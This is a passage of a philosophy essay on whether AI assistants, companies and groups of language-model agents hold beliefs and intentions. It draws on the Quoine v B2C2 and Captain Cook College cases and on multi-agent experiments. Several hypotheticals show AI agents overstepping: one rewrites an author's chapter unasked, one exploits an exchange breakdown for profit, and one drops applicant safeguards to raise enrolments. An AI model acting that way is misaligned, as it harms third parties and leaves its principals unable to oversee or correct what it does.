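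The word fits how Eve's judgement came about, but it doesn't settle whose judgement it is. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, which discusses students who use such assistants, gives two ways to describe the same exchange. One can ask whether the assistant has become part of the student's own cognitive system, as extended mind theorists do, or study how the work is divided among the student, the assistant and their tools, as Hutchins did on ships.

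The loop runs in both directions, so we can't use it to decide between them. Eve's words go to the assistant and come back to her as a suggestion, and the assistant's words go to Eve and come back as a reply, which affects what it writes next. If this makes the assistant part of her thinking, it should equally make her part of the assistant's processing. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) put a chatbot in the role usually given to a person. They ask whether their "Digital Andy", a chatbot that uses philosophical material it can look up without further training, is itself an extended cognitive or computational system. Eve's messages from last week could similarly serve as her assistant's notebook.

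### Eve, the assistant or the pair

Something other than the loop has to determine the owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ludwig the argument that an unconscious state has a definite owner only if it is a disposition to produce a conscious state of the right kind. On this view, Eve is the owner because only she is disposed to think consciously that her parents are short of money. This is a good argument for someone who already thinks that attitudes depend on consciousness, but a functionalist need not accept it.

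The functionalist can reach the same verdict by asking who relies on the judgement. Eve relies on it when she stops sulking, doesn't mention the trip again and offers to get a weekend job. If her mother tells her that the real reason is a family wedding on the same dates, she will change her mind. The assistant only wrote that money *might* be the reason, and if it keeps no record of the conversation, the suggestion won't affect what it writes tomorrow. So, as on the ship, the judgement belongs to one person even though the work is shared. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines the separate question of whether a language model has beliefs by itself.

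It also matters that Eve tested the suggestion against the cancelled holiday and rejected the assistant's second proposal. A sensible person treats a friend's advice the same way, and the friend doesn't become part of her mind by giving it. Otto doesn't check his notebook against anything, so the more carefully Eve thinks about what the assistant writes, the less it resembles his notebook.

Suppose instead that she accepts whatever the assistant tells her. She meets three of Otto's conditions, since she always consults it, it is always available and she automatically endorses its answers. But if these were enough, she would already believe things the assistant has yet to write. Because it could give her an opinion on almost any subject, she would hold an enormous number of beliefs about matters she has never considered. Some might contradict each other, because the assistant's answer can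 depend on how she words the question. Otto's case avoids this problem because he consciously endorsed each entry before it went into the notebook. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether that condition was necessary, which mattered little for notebooks, but the condition is hard to drop for a program that produces new answers.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that people and AI systems can together form a genuine collective agent without any shared consciousness. To do so, the person and the AI system must have aligned goals, contribute different abilities, and interact in a stable and reliable way. An example of different abilities is a doctor who understands a patient's circumstances working with an AI system that finds patterns in thousands of scans.

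Eve and her assistant seem to meet these criteria if she writes to it every night. But a scholar who writes a paper with the help of a search engine very nearly meets them too, and the article says it would be absurd to make the search company's servers part of the scholar's mind. It therefore adds a stricter condition, that each component must be inseparable from the system and indispensable to how it processes information. Eve's assistant fails this condition because she could close the laptop and go on thinking about her parents, and a friend, rather than the assistant, might have pointed out that they were short of money.

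The article also says that the people in such a system keep control of its goals. Because Eve's conversations with the assistant exist to help her, this control makes their system similar to the organisations that Huebner excluded for serving a few powerful people.

Producing results that neither member would have produced alone is also not enough to give a pair beliefs or intentions. The article describes a hiring committee that uses biased software to rate applicants. The members gradually stop questioning the ratings, and the committee ends up discriminating more than it would have without the software. This effect of the interaction is real and important, but it doesn't show that the committee and the software together intended to discriminate. Two people who meet in a corridor and keep stepping the same way also produce a result that neither intended, and nobody thinks the pair wanted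 to block the corridor.

A longer collaboration makes a better case. Imagine that Eve, now a historian, spends a year working with an assistant on a book about a strike. They keep a file of settled claims, and the assistant checks each new chapter against it. In March they add the claim that a pay cut caused the strike. By November Eve suspects that the strike was about safety, but she hasn't reopened the question, and the chapters still have to agree with the file. The claim about pay no longer meets Otto's conditions for being her belief, because she doesn't endorse it when she reads it. It is more like the committee's valuation of the bakery, which stayed in force although Carla disagreed.

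One night, while Eve is asleep, the assistant finds a paragraph in chapter nine that blames the strike on unsafe machinery, and rewrites it to match the file's claim about pay. That claim is active in Bartlett's sense while Eve, the only person involved, is not conscious of it. Rupert could explain the change by citing the file and Eve's standing instruction to keep the chapters consistent. But he would also have to mention how the assistant interpreted the paragraph, since nobody had told it that the paragraph contradicted the file.

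## Companies and their automated systems in court

Companies leave software running overnight, and when it makes an expensive contract, a judge may have to decide what the company knew or intended.

### Thirteen trades in the night

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a dispute between two companies whose programs traded without anyone approving each deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the offers that kept trading going. B2C2 traded there with a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost single-handedly. The program normally calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders to do this, Boonen had it offer to sell one ether for 10 bitcoins. The going rate at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoins.

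On 13 April 2017 the exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own program, which stopped placing orders. The remaining orders gradually ran out. On the night of 19 April, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoins. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

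Quoine argued in its defence that the two customers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had known it. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a term and the other actually knows this. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party did not know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably.

These rules require very specific knowledge. In an 1871 case that the court discusses, a racehorse trainer bought new oats and said he had thought they were old. A seller who knew only that the trainer believed this could still hold him to the contract, but not a seller who knew that the trainer thought he was *promising* old oats. B2C2's program contained orders and prices but nothing about what other traders believed. If B2C2 knew that the customers were mistaken, that knowledge had to be somewhere other than in the program.

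### Asking the programmer

The trial judge thought the court should ask what Boonen, the programmer, knew and intended when he wrote the trading program. He compared the program with a kitchen blender, where the relevant intention is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. A trading program, however, keeps running long after anyone has made a choice about it, so he looked to the programmer instead.

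The majority in the Court of Appeal agreed, but extended the period until the contract was made. Otherwise a programmer could discover a fault in the exchange, leave his program running to profit from it, and truthfully say that he had not known about it when he wrote the code. The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

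They found that he hadn't. He had already lowered the price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoins and then to 10. His main aims were to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had never thought about customers who traded with borrowed money. B2C2 therefore won on the contract. (The majority also held that the customers had made no mistake about the terms, only about how reliably the exchange would work, so Quoine's main argument would have failed anyway.)

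Jonathan Mance dissented. He accepted that the programs had acted "blindly" and that the ordinary rule about mistakes therefore didn't fit. But when B2C2's staff saw the trades the next morning, they knew at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's test was what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances at the time of the trades. Because the mistake was fundamental and easy to put right, he would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades.

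Mance's test may well be fairer, but it doesn't identify anything that B2C2 believed on the night of the trades. If Ana looked in the shed, she would conclude that someone had stolen her bicycle, but she doesn't believe it until she looks. The majority rejected a similar test, which imagined the parties meeting on a trading floor, because the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms.

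The majority identifies the company's knowledge with that of a conscious human being, Boonen. This fits Overgaard and Salice's view, since it doesn't require B2C2 to have any beliefs beyond Boonen's. The approach works well here because one person designed the program and it did only what he had programmed it to do.

### When nobody chose the answer

The court called Boonen's program deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input, and took this to mean that the program couldn't develop responses of its own. Both descriptions fit a program like Boonen's, but a trained model can fit the first without fitting the second. When the AI agent on the loan committee runs without random variation, it always gives the same estimate for the same file, yet no programmer decided what that estimate should be. Its developers knew nothing about the bakery's building, because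 they had never heard of the bakery.

A system that keeps learning makes this problem worse. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, notes that programmers can't fully predict how such a tool will change and lose contact with it once it is on the market. A hospital that buys one may not notice every change either. A court that asks what the programmers or the hospital knew could therefore find that nobody had the relevant knowledge. The trial judge in Singapore expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that one could describe as having "a mind of its own".

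Dividing the work among several programmers causes a different problem. Suppose one sets the fallback price and another, who has never heard of it, knows that the exchange sometimes forces customers to buy at any price. Together they have enough information to conclude that a customer might pay 250 times too much by mistake, but neither has drawn that conclusion. The loan committee did reach a conclusion that no member had reached, but it had a procedure for combining the members' judgements. Nothing has combined what the two programmers know, so it is hard to see why the company would know what follows from it. But if the company doesn't know, it can avoid inconvenient knowledge by keeping its programmers apart.

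### Reading an intention from a system

In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, the legal scholar Elise Bant (2025) thinks that a company's states of mind show in the systems, policies and practices it adopts and keeps using. On this model, which she calls systems intentionality, we often don't need to find a particular person whose state of mind counts as the company's.

She explains this with a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe shows that they mean to bake a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing or a helper follows the steps out of spite, believing they will ruin the cake. If the cook claims to be making a cake but keeps producing pancakes and never changes the recipe, we should conclude that the cook wants pancakes.

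Bant applies the same reasoning to companies. A company that puts a system into operation intends at least to carry out that system. Whether it also intends a particular result depends on the system's design, including which checks are missing. The company presumably knows the system's critical features, because otherwise the system would work only by luck, but it can try to prove that there was a mistake. How the company responds to the results also helps show what it intends, so its intention may become clearer the longer the system runs.

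Bant acknowledges that the analogy with the cook has a limit. The cook has a mind, and the pancakes are evidence of what is in it. A company has no natural mind behind its system, so she says a court has to *construe* the company's intention objectively. Yet she also holds that the system "instantiates" the intention, rather than just providing evidence of an intention located elsewhere. An interpretivist could readily accept this, because on that view the court has nothing further to discover behind the pattern.

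### The college that stopped phoning

Two High Court of Australia judges used reasoning of this kind in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The company, which traded as Captain Cook College, sold online courses costing up to A$20,000. The government paid the fees, and students who remained enrolled past a certain date owed it the fees plus 20%. Recruiters earned a commission on each student still enrolled after that date. The College knew that some recruiters behaved unethically and that many of the people they signed up were unable or unwilling to study.

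Two safeguards limited the damage. An admissions officer phoned applicants about two days after they applied, when the recruiter would not be there, to check that they understood the debt. The College also withdrew students before the date if they weren't taking part online and nobody could reach them. But enrolments were falling and the recruiters complained that the process was difficult. In September 2015 the College arranged for the recruiter to start the call and stay for it, and stopped withdrawing students who couldn't be reached.

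Monthly revenue rose from A$326,125 in August to A$18.9 million in December. Of the roughly 6,000 people who enrolled in this period and passed the date, 86.5% never opened the online learning system.

The College argued that it hadn't intended any misconduct by recruiters. Justice Gordon rejected this. The College knew that the safeguards kept unsuitable people from running up debts, and it removed them because they reduced enrolments. She therefore treated the results as "anticipated and intended". All the judges dismissed the College's appeal.

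The judges who reasoned from the system described the company's intention differently. Bant quotes Gordon's remark that corporations "'think' and act through systems", and that systems are inherently purposive. Justice Edelman wrote that the law treats a corporation as having an intention "as though the system, as a construct, were a natural person". Gordon's words suggest that a company can really have an intention through its system, though her quotation marks around "think" are a reason for caution. Edelman's "as though" is compatible with the company having no such intention. Edelman also referred to systems that senior people had authorised. Bant worries that requiring this authorisation would send courts back to looking for responsible individuals, and would let a company deny knowledge of a practice it had rewarded for years.

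The case doesn't show that a company can have an intention that nobody in it has. The College's chief executive had explained that a partner's online campus had such bad results because it didn't withdraw absent students. The managers who changed the process wanted more enrolments. Rupert could explain the whole episode by what these people knew and wanted. Under Gordon and Edelman's approach, a court doesn't have to establish who had the intention, but that doesn't show that no one had it.

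A better test would be a version with AI, in which the College tells an AI agent to increase the number of students who stay past the date. The agent tries several enrolment processes, finds that the number rises when nobody phones applicants, and stops the calls. None of the staff notices. Bant says that for automated systems we should look at the default settings, the parameters and the choices the system leaves open. In the first week, these would show only that the College wanted more enrolments and hadn't bothered to protect applicants. If the College received complaints for a year and didn't change the agent, her model would support a finding that it intended to enrol people who didn't understand the debt.

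A functionalist might find an intention sooner. The agent stopped the calls because that raised enrolments, so from the first day part of the system acted to achieve a result. But the agent may have had no information about debts or misunderstandings, and then we could ascribe at most an intention to raise enrolments. That intention could belong to the agent rather than the College, as the false position on the ship seemed to belong to the navigation equipment. The case for ascribing it to the College is stronger if the College relies on the agent's results when it hires staff, sets budgets and claims fees.

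Bant denies that code has any autonomy in making decisions. This is more obvious for Boonen's program than for an agent that chooses its own steps. But her method doesn't depend on this claim, because a company's system may include employees, who certainly have autonomy, and she often treats their private reasons as irrelevant.

Bant's model might not have changed the result in Singapore. B2C2's program showed that the company intended to sell ether for 10 bitcoins if orders ran out, but nothing in it picked out customers who were making a mistake. If the exchange had kept failing and causing such trades every month, and B2C2 had left the price unchanged, the company would have found it much harder to argue that it was only protecting itself. Under Bant's model, a company's later conduct also counts, and B2C2 first reported a breakdown and then sued to keep the benefit of the trades. The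 majority, by contrast, thought that what Boonen knew after the contracts were made was outside the relevant period.

### Is the software part of the company's mind?

Bant takes her recipe from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who uses recipes, maps and notes as examples of things outside our heads that help us think. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he proposes that courts should treat a company's algorithms as part of its mind, much as Clark and Chalmers treated Otto's notebook as part of his. He explains in a summary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that this is needed because the law identifies a company's misconduct with that of its employees, so companies could escape most liability by letting algorithms decide who gets a loan or what price to charge.

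Otto already has a mind for his notebook to extend, but it is less clear whose mind a company's algorithms would extend. If they extend the directors' minds, the directors would count as knowing the algorithms' results, even ones they had never heard of. If they extend the company's own mind, someone first has to show that the company has one. Diamantis can propose a legal doctrine without settling this question, but a philosopher would have to settle it before using his proposal to argue for group minds.

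Treating software as part of a bank's mind could also mean crediting the bank with knowing everything the software could work out. The same problem arose when Eve accepted whatever her assistant said. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) moves in this direction by redefining corporate knowledge as a capability to access reliable information, with the aim of giving courts measurable evidence of it. This would help a court decide what a company could have found out, but having access to information doesn't mean the company believed it.

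Diamantis also has a Labor Model, described in the NYU Journal of Law & Business. It treats an algorithm as an employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The algorithm doesn't need to be conscious or a legal person. This model is closer to existing law, and it implies less about the company's mind, because an employee is a separate individual whose acts count as the company's. Bant's model treats the algorithm as one of the means by which the company carries out a plan, rather than as part of the company's mind or as an employee.

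### How much a ruling can prove

Courts ascribe knowledge partly to decide who should pay. The clearest example is the second form of knowledge in the Singapore case. The law deems B2C2 to have known of the mistake if a reasonable person in its position would have known, even if nobody can prove that B2C2 did. Such a ruling therefore doesn't show that a belief existed.

Several of the arguments have the same character. Two commentators on the trial judgment objected that if only knowledge at the moment of the contract mattered, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the doctrine of mistake, "which cannot be correct". Diamantis argues that without a change in the law companies will go unpunished. These are good reasons to adopt a legal rule, but a fact about what would be convenient for victims can't tell us whether a company has beliefs. If courts wanted only to compensate people,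 they could do it without mentioning beliefs at all. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* suggests insurance that pays people harmed by medical AI whoever is at fault. (Moral culpability, which Storrs-Fox discusses, is a further question.)

Even so, courts rely on evidence when they ascribe states of mind. Gordon looked at what information reached the College, what changes it made in response and which result those changes served. A functionalist would want to know the same things. Bant's idea of construing a system as a whole is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it can be tested in the same way. If the College wanted students to get past the date whatever happened to them, we should expect it to drop other checks that got in the way and keep the ones that didn't. The facts a court collects can therefore be evidence for a group attitude, even though its ruling isn't.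 People who think belief requires consciousness can accept all these facts and say that "intention" has an extended sense in law.

### A standing policy, or a judgement at the time?

For most of these purposes a standing state is enough. In the Singapore case, only the program had to be running at the moment of the trade. Nobody had to show that Boonen was thinking about ether on the night of 19 April, or even that he was awake. The court did ask about his past thoughts, including whether he had ever "turned his mind" to customers with loans, and it allowed for something he might have learned later.

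Two other commentators, whom the court quotes, suggested that a programmer's state of mind might still exist at the time of the trade as long as nobody had changed the code in a way inconsistent with that state of mind. This may work well as a legal rule, but it is odd if taken literally, because code can stay the same after its programmer has changed his mind, forgotten it or died. If the intention still exists then, it seems to be in the code or the company's practice rather than in the programmer, which brings us back to Bant's view.

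Bant's model also suits standing intentions better than momentary ones, because she wants courts to look at a system as a whole and over time. A year of complaints and unchanged settings may show what the College was willing to do, but not that it was making a judgement on a particular day. The College's policy was active in Bartlett's sense each time it led someone to claim fees for a student who had never logged on. The court did not need to identify a separate act of judging by the College for each claim.

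A stricter question about timing could arise if B2C2 had an AI agent monitoring the exchange. At two in the morning, the agent notices that prices elsewhere haven't moved, concludes that Quoine's exchange has broken down, and leaves the fallback price in place because it will bring a large profit. The agent seems to have made a judgment with the right content at a definite time. But the Singapore test depends on what the programmer or the person running the algorithm knew, and they are all asleep. Diamantis could count the agent's conclusion as B2C2's knowledge straight away. Bant would ask whether B2C2 had set up the agent to exploit breakdowns, or had let it do so before. If this was the first time and nobody had foreseen it, B2C2 would have no clear intention to exploit the breakdown under her model, even though the agent's conclusion affected what the company did that night.

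## Language models that settle on a shared convention

An AI agent can seem to judge that an exchange has broken down while everyone who set up the agent is asleep. Most agents of this kind run on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a passage. It helps to know what one such agent contributes before asking whether a group of them could have a belief or a goal.

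### One model's beliefs

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin points out that one system can be correctly described at several levels. Shevlin therefore thinks the most common argument against ascribing beliefs to a language model, that it only predicts the next word, is hasty. An account of how a model computes the next word leaves open whether it also has beliefs, just as an account of the ship's navigator's neurons leaves open whether he does.

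Other objections concern what a model's states are about. Some philosophers hold that a state is about rain only if it has the right causal connection to rain, and a language model has usually met rain only in text. Others think that a state can't genuinely be about anything without a history of natural selection. Shevlin sets these views aside, so he doesn't claim to show that models have beliefs in a demanding sense. But he criticises the compromise view that users merely play along, as readers do with characters in a novel. A role normally has someone who plays it, so anyone who holds this view must still explain what is playing the assistant. He develops an alternative view, that models may have something like beliefs and desires to a limited degree.

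*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes studying a model's attitudes by examining its internals. A neural network has weights, which training fixes, and activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Chalmers suggests that the weights encode a model's standing attitudes and the activations its occurrent ones, meaning those active at the moment. He would like researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists a model's attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win.

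We can find out what an activation represents by asking what it carries information about and what the system uses it for. Chalmers describes an experiment that tested both. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained a second program to detect from the network's activity whether a given square held a black tile. The activity could correlate with the tile without affecting the network's moves, so they changed it to the pattern for a white tile. The network then made moves that suited a white tile. The state was active in Bartlett's sense because it affected what the network did next. The network was also already using the state, so Crane's complaint about access, that it involves only a content waiting to be used, doesn't apply here.

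Thought logging is still a long way off. Researchers have found a pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But identifying which concepts are active doesn't show what proposition they form. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition, and current methods are poor at telling these apart. A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable log either, because it often misdescribes or leaves out what led to the answer.

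Another difficulty is that a model might often judge something without having a standing belief about it. When researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it didn't complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. A person who relied on a claim so inconsistently would hardly count as believing it. Chalmers notes that a model's answers to many questions depend on the wording of the prompt, which suggests that it makes different judgements at different times.

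None of this requires the model to feel anything. Chalmers defines a broad class of "generalized" attitudes that don't need a mind, and by that standard even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. He thinks logging a system's conscious states would be much harder, because it would take a theory of how computation gives rise to experience. A phenomenal intentionality theorist can accept the Othello result and say the model's activity is about tiles only because people invented and understand the game. Chalmers suggests that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the human languages they use, which sounds like derived intentionality.

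A thought log covers one running model. If 24 copies run side by side, each has its own activations, and only the messages or signals they exchange connect them. An attitude of the whole group would have to depend on those exchanges.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed how much a group can settle through very simple exchanges in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They had copies of a language model play a naming game. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each agent chooses a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains the rules and a record of its last five turns, including what its partners chose. The prompt doesn't mention a population, and agents get no reward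 for agreement beyond the pair.

In a population of 24, most early choices clash. An agent that has just failed to match its partner tends to switch to the partner's letter, while one that has matched keeps its own. Several letters are about equally common for a while, until one gets ahead. Agents then encounter it more often, and soon everyone is choosing it. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached agreement by about the fifteenth round, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing from all 26 letters. No agent was in charge, and none had been told there was a group to agree with.

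Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, though they should have settled on each about equally often if the letters were interchangeable. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. Yet populations tended to settle on M. The researchers call this a collective bias.

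The bias appears by an agent's third turn. Suppose an agent chose M while its partner chose Q, then switched to Q while its partner chose M. On its next turn, it chooses M about 85% of the time. If M and Q are swapped in that history, the agent chooses Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, the third choice is M in 56% of cases. Agents therefore meet partners who choose M slightly more often, which makes them more likely to choose M themselves, and M's lead grows.

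The individual agents have this bias too, though it shows only once the game has given them a history. An agent with an empty memory has no preference between Q and M, but these percentages describe how a single agent responds to a given history, and they are lopsided. Rupert could explain the outcome by the agents' individual dispositions and the rule that pairs them. The finding is still a useful warning to anyone who tests models for bias one at a time, because a test on agents with no history would have missed the bias.

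Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn a settled convention by adding agents that always chose the other letter. When there were enough of these, the rest of the population changed over. The number needed ranged from 2% of the population to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure came from a population of 48, where it amounts to a single agent. Comparable laboratory experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%. The letter that a model favoured was harder to dislodge, and Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any added agents.

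### Does the population believe anything?

An observer might say that the population "decided on M". The content this ascribes to the population is hard to specify because the letters in the game don't name anything. The best candidate is probably "M is the letter to choose". Ascribing this even to a single agent is a little strained, because the agent is prompted to predict a player's next choice, and the program then treats the prediction as the agent's own move.

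The timing looks more promising, though it isn't enough to show that the group makes a judgment. The change from disagreement to agreement has a beginning and an end, as an episode of judging should, and each agent's memory of recent turns shapes what it does during that period. But Ashery and colleagues describe the change as symmetry breaking, a term physicists use for processes such as the cooling of a magnet. As the iron cools, its atoms line up in one of several directions that were equally possible beforehand. This also happens over a definite period, and nobody thinks the magnet is judging anything.

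A settled population also has no expectations beyond those of its members. If the agents expect anything, each expects its next partner to choose M. The loan committee was a better candidate for having beliefs of its own because it held that the bakery qualified while every member denied it.

When the population gives up M under pressure, each agent can fairly be described as giving up a claim because the evidence has turned against it. What its recent partners chose is evidence of what its next partner will choose. This description doesn't fit the population as a whole, which had nothing to be right or wrong about. M was the best choice for exactly as long as the others were choosing it. Driving on the left in Britain is similar. Each driver has beliefs about what other drivers will do, and these keep the practice going without Britain itself believing anything. If Parliament debated the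 rule and changed it because of accidents at the Channel ports, that would be a much better case of a group attitude, since a body would have considered a question and answered it for a reason.

Wray's view that groups accept claims rather than believe them doesn't help much here either. A football club's board can adopt a position because it serves the club, but these agents have no procedure for adopting a letter because it serves the population, and they don't know that the population exists. So the convention seems to be a stable pattern in what the members do and expect. It could still help a group form attitudes about other things. If agents that maintain a computer network came to use "M" for a particular server, they could then record that M is faulty, a claim that could be false.

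### Ten agents guess a number

Agents in the naming game succeed by becoming alike, but Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a task in which becoming alike usually leads to failure. Ten agents each choose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents there are.

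Suppose the target is 53. If all ten agents say 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all move up to 6, it is 60, which is too high. They could go back and forth like this for ever, because ten equal whole numbers can't add up to 53. If seven of them stay at 5 and three move to 6, they succeed, but then they have to start behaving differently from one another without any discussion. (A single agent could simply narrow down the target, and Riedl doesn't claim that the groups do better than one agent would.)

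Riedl wanted to measure synergy, which is information that the group carries and no member carries alone. Suppose a staircase light has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when exactly one switch is up. Someone who can see only one switch has no idea whether the light is on, but someone who can see both knows. Together the switches carry one bit of information about the light, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, and neither carries any of it alone. Two thermometers in the same room show the opposite, redundancy, because the second gives mostly the same information as the first.

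One of his tests takes two agents at a time and asks what their present guesses reveal about their next ones. It divides this information into four parts:

information from both = only in A + only in B + in either one + only in the two together

Another test measures synergy across the whole group. It takes the amount of information the group's present error provides about its next error, then subtracts the amount each agent's guess provides separately. If the present error provides 0.5 bits and each of the ten guesses provides 0.02, the score is 0.3. A score above zero indicates synergy, but a negative score doesn't rule it out, because the test subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it.

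Short runs of guesses contain accidental patterns, so Riedl compared the real data with scrambled versions. In one version, he shifted the agents' guesses in time, so that each agent kept its own pattern of guesses but no longer lined up with the others. He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first set contained only the rules. The second added a persona for each agent, with a name, occupation, personality and values. The third also told the agents to think about what the others might do.

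Synergy appeared under all three sets of instructions, including the bare rules, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. On the whole-group test, only about 3.5% of the groups showed a significant result individually at the 5% level, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. The pooled result was highly significant, which can happen when many groups lean slightly in the same direction. It is therefore difficult to identify any particular group that carried information its members lacked.

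The instructions had more effect on how the groups were organised. Personas made the agents differ from one another more consistently, and also telling them to think about others strengthened this effect. One agent, for example, defended a guess near the middle by citing its experience of corralling cattle. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents were also told to think about others. Even then, the third agent's guess typically added no information beyond that in the most informative pair. The agents seem to have coordinated by adjusting to the shared feedback, without needing any larger structure.

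None of this made the groups significantly more successful overall. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this as a need for agents to work toward the same goal while contributing different things. His evidence that the added instruction improved performance by increasing synergy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). He found similar patterns with three other capable models. Agents running on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept going back and forth, and those running on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, could get stuck endlessly trying to interpret the feedback.

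*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents this study as a way to check the common claim that a team of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts. It recounts Riedl's results, but the most important next step is for someone else to repeat the experiment on other tasks, since Riedl used only one. He also warns that synergy is hard to estimate from so few rounds. His pairwise test would miss information that only three or more agents carry together.

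He also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness, since it occurs in very simple learning systems and in models of how diseases spread. Integrated information, which some scientists propose as a measure of consciousness, is a related but separate quantity. Synergy isn't enough for belief either, since the two staircase switches jointly carry information about the light without having beliefs about it. Chalmers's way of finding content depends on use as well as information, whereas Riedl's measures show only what the agents' guesses predict.

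### When a group acts as one agent

A group might also have a goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for this based only on behaviour. The test compares a detailed model, in which every member makes its own decisions, with a simpler one, in which a single agent pursues a single goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model gives the right predictions, including after changes such as altered rewards. Changing the detailed model and then simplifying it must give the same result as simplifying it first and then making the corresponding change.

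In one of their examples, two agents have exactly the same goal. We can imagine they exchange files and each has to choose an old or a new format. The table shows how many points both receive.

| | Second agent: old | Second agent: new |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: old** | 1 | 0 |
| **First agent: new** | 0 | 2 |

If both agents use the new format, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both use the old one, because switching alone would reduce the score from 1 to 0. The detailed model therefore allows two stable outcomes. The simpler model allows only one, because a single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. The pair fails the test, even though both agents have the same goal.

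The result depends on how the agents reason, so a shared goal is not enough to make a group behave as one agent. In the version above, each agent does the best it can given what the other is doing. If each instead assumed that the other would adapt, both would pick the new format, and Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair would then pass.

We could ask the same question about the naming game. Suppose a population has settled on M, and the experimenters then announce that matching on Q will earn 300 points, while matching on M still earns 100. A single agent controlling all 24 choices would switch at once. If the population stayed with M, it would be like the pair stuck with the old format. Nobody seems to have run this version, although Ashery and colleagues suggest studying unequal rewards in later work.

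A group can also pass the test with a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic, a common machine learning design. A news site might use it to choose headlines. The critic predicts how many readers will click on each headline, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor picks the headline with the highest prediction. If readers click on one headline 3% of the time and on another 5% of the time, the critic learns these figures and the actor picks the second. If tastes change and the first headline rises to 7%, the critic updates its prediction and the actor switches to the first. Neither part aims at clicks, but together they behave like one agent that does. The paper proves that the simpler model is correct for a basic version of this design, in which the actor makes a single choice.

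Passing can be a matter of degree. The paper simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. It then tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. When each country adopted the median vote, this method removed about 89% of the error of a crude baseline that ignored changes in what citizens wanted. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the method did slightly worse than the baseline. That makes sense, because a country whose decisions depend on who happens to be picked doesn't have steady preferences of its own.

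Any behavioural test of this kind risks being too generous. Even a stone does as well as it can at a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore test whether a candidate's behaviour changes with its circumstances. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't pass this stricter test if none of its members adapts. For example, a population made up entirely of the naming game's committed agents would unanimously choose Q without pursuing any goal.

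Rupert would point out that the detailed model predicts the headlines just as well as the simpler one, so attributing a goal to the whole adds nothing. The authors defend the simpler model on practical grounds: sometimes it is the only one we can use, because the detailed model is too slow to calculate or nobody knows what it is. They say they aren't trying to capture everything philosophers mean by agency, but an interpretivist might think they have captured most of what matters. Their test also gives interpretivists a reason, which they have often lacked, to say that some groups of cooperative agents are *not* agents themselves.

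### From information and goals to attitudes

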